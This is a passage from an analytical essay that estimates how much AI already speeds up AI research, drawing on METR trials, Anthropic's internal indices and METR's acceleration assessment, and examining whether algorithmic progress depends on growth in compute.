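| Algorithms stop improving | 5.6 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 2.4 |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve twice as fast | 3.5 |

By these figures, growth in spending and progress in algorithms matter about equally. But stopping all algorithmic progress would also remove the contribution of human researchers. Removing only AI's help, at a research uplift of 1.4, would lengthen the wait from 3.3 to 3.8 years. The table also treats the parts as independent. In Davidson's full simulation they are connected, so a freeze on spending would leave researchers with fewer chips and slow algorithmic progress.

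Forecast progress also depends on how strong the bottlenecks in research are. Davidson's production functions give slower progress than the simpler Cobb-Douglas form, in which a large increase in one input can more easily make up for a shortage of another.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that if full automation needs a fixed amount of effective compute, a faster final transition goes with a later date for full automation, because earlier AI systems can do fewer research tasks and so speed up progress less. A short transition from 20 to 100 percent of tasks can therefore follow a period with a weak research loop. A strong loop during a long period of partial automation could bring full automation closer without a sudden jump.

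Potlogea and Ho tested how GATE's results change when investors have less reason to spend. To represent research benefits that go to others, they made the model's planner count only a tenth of research spending when estimating what research would bring. Initial investment in AI barely changed. They then added a 50 percent chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks. Together, the two changes cut initial investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent.

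Doubt about what AI will eventually do reduced investment much more than the loss of research benefits did, which supports the idea that investors' expectations are an important part of the revenue-compute loop. However, even 15 percent is far above what the world spends, so the test shows the direction of the effect but gives little idea of its size.

Adding the restriction on workers changing tasks slowed the economy further. With all three changes, world output still grew 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation. In the default version, growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI could do only 30 percent of tasks. Labour bottlenecks and weaker investment therefore delayed the acceleration but did not prevent it. These tests do not cover the research loop, because GATE has no direct link from AI to research speed.

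The August revision of the AI Futures Model included two changes that affect the research loop. One is that the forecasters now simulate the training run a company needs before better algorithms can improve its leading model, whereas they previously treated the improvement as immediate. This made the later stages of automation somewhat slower. The change is realistic, and it reduces the research loop's speed advantage over the revenue-compute loop.

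The other change corrects an error in earlier versions of the model, which assumed that today's progress was what people would have achieved without AI. As AI began to speed up research, this assumption understated the growth of effective compute, so the model linked each year's gain in capability to too small an increase. When the model later simulated the faster growth, it in effect counted AI assistance twice, and its forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was too early. Any forecaster who extrapolates a recent trend and then adds a speed-up from AI risks the same error.

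Changing a model's inputs can affect its forecasts as much as changing its structure. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months after the model's release. He did so before the project added uplift and revenue as methods.

### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, offers a partial check on this kind of forecasting. It describes AI progress through 2027 and forecasts both company revenue and how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project has since compared the pace of actual progress with the scenario's timeline. If a measure reaches some value after 12 months in the scenario but takes 16 months in reality, progress on that measure is running at 75 percent of the forecast pace.

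In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was very roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. Kokotajlo uses 75 percent. At that pace the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028.

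The higher figure in August does not necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the forecasters had changed the list of predictions. They removed old ones about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025. They also began estimating uplift separately for public models and for models that companies use only internally.

Uplift lagged much further behind the scenario than the other measures did, partly because the forecasters now believe AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought. In a hypothetical example, a scenario has the gain from AI start at 10 percent and double every seven and a half months, reaching 40 percent after 15 months. The actual gain starts at 5 percent and doubles just as fast, reaching 20 percent after 15 months. The scenario reached 20 percent in half that time, so the measured pace is only 50 percent of the scenario's, even though the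 growth rates are identical.

The gap in uplift is therefore good evidence that the forecasters overestimated how much AI was helping research when they wrote the scenario, but weaker evidence that this help has grown more slowly than they expected. The distinction affects the dates considerably, because a lower starting point delays the Automated Coder by a fixed number of doublings, while slower growth lengthens every remaining doubling.

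Revenue forecasts are easier to check than uplift forecasts because companies report their sales and outsiders can compare them with the scenario. The same group made both the original uplift forecast and the later estimate, which relied partly on surveys that probably exaggerate uplift. A more accurate revenue forecast would not show that the revenue-compute loop is the stronger one. Sales can match a forecast because customers adopted existing models quickly, and an accurate sales forecast does not show how much compute the company bought as a result.

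## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasters have to guess how much AI currently speeds up AI research, because the best-controlled studies took place outside the AI companies and the figures from inside them have no control group. In randomised trials, AI shortened or lengthened the time programming tasks took by at most about a fifth. But in October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

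### Randomised trials of coding tools

METR ran the first trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. In a later account, METR (2026) reports a slowdown of 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, since the models of early 2025 were much weaker. The misjudgement still matters for estimates that rely on people's judgement of their own speed.

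A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers needed 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less, or coding uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals extend to 9 percent more time, so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR thinks the true effect was larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

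A trial can miss much of AI's effect if programmers leave out a few tasks. In a hypothetical example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 4 percent of the time on eight of them and cuts the other two to an hour each. All ten then take about 79 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.27. If the programmer submits only the eight tasks on which AI saves 4 percent, the trial measures an uplift of 1.04.

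METR believes that only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing for this reason, which limits the bias. But it also had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once, and it calls the data very weak evidence for how much the uplift had grown. The trial's result is probably a lower bound on the uplift in open-source programming from the tools of late 2025.

### What engineers produce and what they report

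Finished code gives some indication of how engineers' output has changed at one AI company. Epoch AI examined the changes that 41 core contributors made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Three AI models estimated how many hours each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced at least 24 hours' worth of work on 8.2 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The share was 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025, but that was only about two of 101 working days.

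Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have written less code or solved the same problem more simply. For the typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was also 2.5 times the lowest. The timing of the increase is more informative than the level of the estimates, because most of the increase came in 2026, after the period that METR's second trial mainly covers.

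In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of two days, for example, but the display may add little to the project. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work in three differently worded questions, respondents reported median gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

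The median answer to one of those questions was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. If those medians are accurate, the gain above 1 doubled about every seven months, somewhat more slowly than in Kokotajlo's extrapolation.

METR doubts that the true gains were this large. Its own employees, who know how badly people judged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

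Anthropic's staff polls give higher numbers but use weaker methods. About 130 employees answered the Slack poll that produced the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the later estimate of 12 was double what employees had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because one person's gain does not translate into an equal gain for the whole company.

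METR also suspects that Anthropic's employees imagine doing all their present tasks by hand, including those they would have skipped without AI. We can roughly correct for this using METR's own survey, in which a threefold speed-up (a gain of 2) corresponded to a gain in value of 0.4 to 1, or 20 to 50 percent as much. Applying the same ratio to Anthropic's fourfold figure (a gain of 3) gives a gain in value of 0.6 to 1.5, or an uplift of 1.6 to 2.5. This assumes that Anthropic's engineers choose their tasks much as METR's respondents do, which nobody has checked.

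### Operating data from Anthropic and OpenAI

By mid-2026 Claude was writing about 80 percent of Anthropic's new code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The resulting speed-up depends on how much time engineers used to spend writing code and how much they now spend checking it. If writing code took 30 percent of an engineer's week and Claude took over 80 percent of that, the same work would take 24 percent less time, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. If checking Claude's code then added back a tenth of a week, the speed-up would fall to about 1.2 times. Human review did become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

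Code volume is also a poor measure. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, but according to tokenfeed, an AI news site, the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain, which it puts somewhat below the fourfold result of its poll.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index that grades its AI research and engineering by how much of the work Claude does. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

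Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and a company can delegate a great deal without finishing its research sooner. If Claude's 26 percent took no human time, and people would otherwise have done all of it themselves, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Time spent supervising Claude and tasks that nobody would have done by hand lower that figure, while Claude's help with the rest of the work raises it.

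The grades may also be unreliable. Anthropic derived them from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Still, a jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large to dismiss as a grading error. Anthropic's way of working clearly changed within six months, though the effect on its pace is unclear.

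In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had risen 100-fold, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less. The figure measures an input to research, and OpenAI's statement does not indicate how much research the extra compute produced.

### Research tasks without human help

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) presents two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, including building and running the experiments, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they fit the distinction between coding uplift and research uplift.

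OpenAI has published data on a larger number of its own research tasks. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that its models completed only 86 percent of the shortest tasks, those that would take a person less than 15 minutes, without human intervention. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was about the same as the average. On METR's software tasks, Mythos Preview had the same success rate at three hours. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would reach about four hours, 16 times the length on OpenAI's research tasks.

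Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but a gap this wide is good evidence that benchmarks overstate what models can do alone in research. It is weaker evidence of how much models speed up researchers, because a model that needs two corrections during a four-hour task can still save a researcher most of that time. The flat trend is also ambiguous, because as models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length.

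### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve and then estimate how much of any acceleration AI caused. Anthropic has to do this because its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold once its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI's help plausibly explains the difference.

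In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in a fuller version it showed to METR. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

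Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI in its September system card for Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5-fold or more in that card and at about 1.7-fold in the later card for Haiku 5.5. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

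That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the twofold estimate behind the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with the company's own version of the ECI and included unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

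That interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The benchmark tasks also have answers that are easy to check, so the scores may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work.

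METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less certain of its guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Employees told METR that they still use models mainly as assistants, which agrees with Anthropic's index.

The strongest reason for caution is that outsiders can't check whether AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports other critics' objection that Anthropic's compute spending seems to have grown even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this objection, since companies also buy compute for experiments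 and for running AI agents. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

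### From faster progress to research uplift

METR's estimate describes how fast capabilities grow, which depends on both research and growth in training compute. If the contribution from compute stayed the same, all of the acceleration must have come from better algorithms and data, so research must have sped up by a larger factor than capability growth did.

Take the old rate of progress as 1, of which algorithms supplied 0.42 on the older estimate. If the rate is now 2, algorithms supply 1.42. AI caused 80 percent of the increase, so without AI they would supply only 0.62. The research uplift is then 1.42/0.62, or about 2.3. In general,

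$$\text{research uplift} = \frac{a + (p-1)}{a + (1-h)(p-1)}$$

where *p* is the new pace relative to the old one, *a* is the share of earlier growth that came from algorithms, and *h* is the fraction of the acceleration that AI caused. The table uses METR's guess of 80 percent for *h*.

| Pace relative to the earlier rate | Research uplift if algorithms supplied 42% of earlier growth | Research uplift if they supplied 60% |
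|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's plausible range) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (with other developers' models) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 (high end of METR's plausible range) | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The uplift estimate depends as much on the guess about AI's role as on the measured pace. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, the research uplift would be about 1.5 in both columns. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025, so the total uplift could be somewhat higher.

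### From coding uplift to research uplift

The reports from engineers allow a second estimate. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Researchers also have to wait while experiments run. If *c*, *e* and *j* are the shares of a project's time that coding, experiments and judgement take without AI, Amdahl's law gives

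$$\text{research uplift} = \frac{1}{c/u_c + e/u_e + j/u_j}$$

where each *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up that part. The table shows the result when AI speeds up coding and nothing else.

| Coding uplift | Coding is 30% of the work | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (METR's second trial, returning programmers) | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll on Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
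| 12 (Anthropic's poll of October 2026) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

If coding is half the work, even the twelvefold coding speedup reported by Anthropic's employees gives a research uplift of only 1.8. In that case, coding help alone could not explain the uplift of 2.0 to 2.3 implied by METR's main estimate. Either coding is more than half the work, or AI also saves time on experiments and judgement, or METR's estimate is too high.

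Help with judgement is the most interesting of these possibilities because it can also reduce the time spent on experiments. Suppose coding takes half of a project, experiments 30 percent and judgement 20 percent. If AI makes coding four times as fast and judgement 1.5 times as fast, and helps researchers avoid a quarter of their experiments, the research uplift is about 2.1. Without the help on experiments and judgement, it would be 1.6. The Kirgis case studies and OpenAI's task data suggest that models could not yet supply this judgement alone in mid-2026. They may still have improved the judgement of the people using them, and Anthropic's unreleased models that autumn were more capable.

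Naam is much more pessimistic about the loop as a whole, arguing that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength here means loop gain, the present gain is 0.1 to 0.2. That would correspond to a research uplift of only about 1.3 to 1.6 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, which spreads the uplift over 16 ECI points.

METR's main estimate, an uplift of 2.3, gives a higher gain of about 0.34 in the same calibration. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the uplift is 2.0 and the gain is about 0.6. Naam's broader claim, that the loop could not yet sustain itself, is therefore compatible with METR's result, but his factor of 5 to 10 looks too large for Anthropic in late 2026. These estimates are averages over many months, and the newest models may add more per point.

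### The range and how to narrow it

For Anthropic in autumn 2026, the evidence is consistent with a research uplift of roughly 1.3 to 3. A value near 2 fits METR's main estimate and also the staff polls, if they are discounted generously for exaggeration. A value of 1.5 is also easy to defend, since it requires only that AI caused half of the acceleration or that the pace rose less than METR thinks. The trials don't rule out the upper part of the range, because they tested older tools on other work. Anthropic may be ahead of other developers, none of which has had a comparable public assessment.

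Better surveys would help a little. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers about the value of work rather than its speed. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, the division of their research spending among people, data and compute, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. The growth rate would show how fast algorithms improve, but not how much of the improvement AI caused.

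A company could settle more of this by experiment. When a new model is ready, the company could randomly choose half of its research teams to get access at once and give the other half access a month or two later. It would then compare how far each half reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The teams would have to keep their findings separate in the meantime, and many would have to take part because research results vary so much by chance. But nobody would have to work without AI, so the experiment would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. It would also measure how much research effort rises with each additional ECI point, a number that Cunningham and colleagues could only compare with a threshold of 15 percent.

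## Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

Estimates of research uplift attribute faster progress to AI or to people, but both need compute to test their ideas. If algorithms improve only while compute grows, part of the progress attributed to the research loop is due to the money that bought the compute. That can change whether the research loop or the revenue loop contributes more to progress.

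If the research uplift is 2 and better models caused a third of the growth in spending on training compute, then by the accounting used earlier, the research loop supplies about 21 percent of the growth in effective compute and the revenue-compute loop about 15 percent. But if half of the algorithmic gains would have been impossible or useless without the compute that companies added, the research loop alone accounts for only about 11 percent, less than the revenue-compute loop.

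Better algorithms could depend on compute in two ways. Finding them may require experiments, in which case a shortage of chips slows discovery. Some improvements may also help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, in which case a shortage leaves good discoveries unused.

### Replacing experiments with thought

A researcher who can't afford ten experiments may be able to think harder and run only the best two. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this works at AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their equation for algorithmic progress is like Forethought's, except in how it combines research compute, *K*, and research labour, *L*, into research effort, *F*:

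$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\eta-1}{\eta}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\eta-1}{\eta}}\right)^{\frac{\eta}{\eta-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on compute, and η is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If η is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If η is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how much the other can add. If η is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form that Forethought used.

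The table shows how much research effort rises when AI multiplies research labour and compute stays fixed. Compute has a weight of two thirds, as in the earlier worked example, and both inputs start at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 1.7 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 1.22 | 3.2 | 20 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.19 | 2.2 | 4.6 | No limit |
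| 0.5 (complements) | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If compute also rose tenfold, tenfold labour would raise research effort tenfold in every row.

The factor of 1.7 is Greenblatt's August estimate of how much AI multiplied research labour. At that level the first three rows nearly agree, because one percent more labour initially adds about a third of a percent to research effort in each. They differ substantially only once AI adds a great deal of labour. So unless compute and labour are almost perfect complements, how easily one can replace the other matters much more late in partial automation than it does now.

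Tom Davidson describes the last column as a ceiling in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With complements and fixed compute, progress can't exceed a certain speed, however many AI researchers a company adds and however fast they think. In the formula above, the ceiling is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}}$$

The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity η approaches 1, from 1.5 times the starting speed at 0.5 to about 38 times at 0.9. The term "complements" therefore covers both a severe bottleneck and one that nobody would notice for years.

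### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate η from what companies buy. A company that keeps its costs down shifts towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and it shifts further if the inputs replace each other easily:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \eta \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, the company ends up with ten times as much compute per employee when η is 1, and a hundred times as much when η is 2.

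The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimate of η is 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

A second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near frontier size that a company could afford, because results from tiny models may not carry over to larger ones. Whitfill and Wu calculate this number by dividing the company's research compute by the compute of its training runs. Training runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they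 could not replace these experiments with people. In this version η is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and researchers are perfect complements.

The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the second version's central input, never changes in their data. They warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second version's equation, which makes it less impressive that this version accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

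The assumed ratio is doubtful too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

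Whitfill and Wu report that their results hold up qualitatively under several checks, but one check changes the first answer from substitutes to complements. When they calculate the price of compute differently, η falls from 2.58 to 0.89. This matters little during partial automation, because an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at nearly 30 times the starting speed. But an estimate this sensitive to how compute is priced is weak evidence.

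They offer a reason to take the second version seriously. Adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Having the same term on both sides weakens this argument. Both versions also treat all labour as alike, so they can't represent AI that thinks faster or better than the people it assists.

### What researchers expect

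AI researchers' views tend to fall between the two estimates. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers expected experiments to limit progress even with abundant AI labour, because experiments take time to run. But they thought AI could make much more progress with the same chips by removing subtle bugs, stopping failing experiments early, or concentrating on improvements that need no large experiments, such as the software around a model.

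They estimated, with great uncertainty, that progress in that scenario would be 2 to 20 times its present pace. If "abundant" means unlimited and compute has a weight of two thirds, those ceilings correspond to an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of about 0.63 to 0.88, which would make them mild complements.

A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guessed that the same researchers with a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. This implies an elasticity of progress to compute of about 0.43. It is only one person's guess, but it would give labour more influence than the two-thirds weight on compute suggests.

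In their time-horizon model, Whitfill and colleagues made the much stronger assumption that research labour has no effect, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. This assumption fits poorly with METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, unless the company's experiment compute was growing fast enough to keep the extra labour busy.

The ease of substituting labour for compute matters more after full automation, when labour can grow as fast as software. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute has a weight of about two thirds in research. In the Cobb-Douglas case with fixed compute, this cuts the returns to software research to a third, lowering their central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought's correction for the same problem was much smaller, lowering its estimate from 4 to 3.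 A company below this threshold would need a growing supply of chips to keep accelerating, and the revenue-compute loop is one way to pay for them.

### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Even researchers with plenty of chips for experiments may find algorithms that help only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by looking for the discoveries that made language models more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, a gain that Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated at 22,000 times.

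They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component from a model, retrain it and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same accuracy. They used a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and tested components such as the optimiser and the way the model represents word order. Most of these components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

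The gains from the components also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from the older LSTM type of network, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for innovations that the team had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100-fold, which left more than 99 percent of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

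In scaling experiments, the team trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each type improved with compute. The Transformer's advantage grew as the runs got larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage.

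The other scale-dependent change concerned how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Influential advice from 2020 put too little into data, and researchers corrected it in 2022. The mistake wastes little compute in small runs but more in large ones, and correcting it was worth a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. All the remaining changes contributed a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the gains from all the changes gives about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this on a logarithmic scale.

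At $10^{16}$ operations, less than a millionth of the 2023 budget, algorithmic progress was only about 20-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 37 percent of the gain at 2023 budgets, so the other 63 percent appeared only because training runs grew. Over eleven years, the gains average about 1.3-fold a year at the small scale and 2.1-fold at the large one. Cunningham and colleagues give higher rates from the same research, 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold.

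If algorithms supply 42 percent of the growth in effective compute, as in the earlier growth accounting, and 63 percent of their gains need larger runs, then compute contributes to about 85 percent of growth instead of 58 percent. At a research uplift of 1.4, AI assistance supplies about 12 percent of growth, but only 4 of those 12 percentage points would come from gains that need no extra compute. These figures give compute the most credit possible, since someone had to invent the Transformer before large runs could benefit from it.

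Scale dependence also makes the speed of algorithmic progress hard to define, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that discovers nothing new and trains the same improved kind of Transformer every year with more compute. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay exactly twice as good as ordinary Transformers, so by that measure the growth rate is zero.

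The study's experiments are too small to show conclusively that the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is wrong, though Cunningham and colleagues think they do. The study extrapolates across a factor of about a million in compute, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would change the result considerably. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also includes no experiments on data and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. It is good evidence that some of the largest past gains depended on scale, but weaker evidence about what share of the gains did, and it can't show whether the discoveries of 2026 also depend on scale.

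### What would happen if compute stopped growing

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues gives a simple limiting case. The usual assumption is that capability, *C*, equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, $A \times T$. They compare it with

$$C = \min(A,T) \times T$$

Better algorithms now help only until *A* reaches *T*. Beyond that point, the company's training runs can't use further improvements. The table shows the difference with invented numbers.

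| Algorithmic efficiency | Training compute | Capability, usual assumption | Capability, limiting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

Between the second and third rows, researchers make algorithms ten times better, but capability stays the same. In the last row, the company doubles its compute and capability quadruples, because the larger run can also use more of what the researchers had already found. Someone who tracked only capability would attribute the whole increase to the new chips.

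Once algorithms are ahead, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency falls from 1 to 0, and its elasticity to training compute rises from 1 to 2. The research loop's gain therefore drops to zero, and the training-compute term doubles. Real algorithms probably lie somewhere between this case and the usual assumption. But the earlier estimate of 0.59 for the research loop assumed that capability responds to algorithms as it does to compute, which is unreliable when algorithmic gains depend on scale.

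Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A company that doubles its chips every few months has little reason to look for methods that suit small runs. It also cannot test methods that need far more compute than it has, which may be why nobody has a stock of proven designs for bigger machines. If compute stopped growing, researchers or AI systems might turn to methods that get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call such a shift directed technical change.

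This reply is plausible, but it depends on a search that the large companies have had little reason to attempt. Gundlach and colleagues, however, note that an algorithm that will matter at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so a shortage of compute would make the best ideas harder to recognise as well as to use.

Dependence on scale does not hold the research loop back while compute keeps growing several-fold a year. The gains from the two loops multiply, because each new chip makes earlier discoveries more valuable. Scale dependence would hold the research loop back if chip supplies or budgets tightened before full automation, the same situation in which its supporters expect it to take over from compute.

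### GPT-5's smaller training run

OpenAI's GPT-5 looks like a counterexample. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

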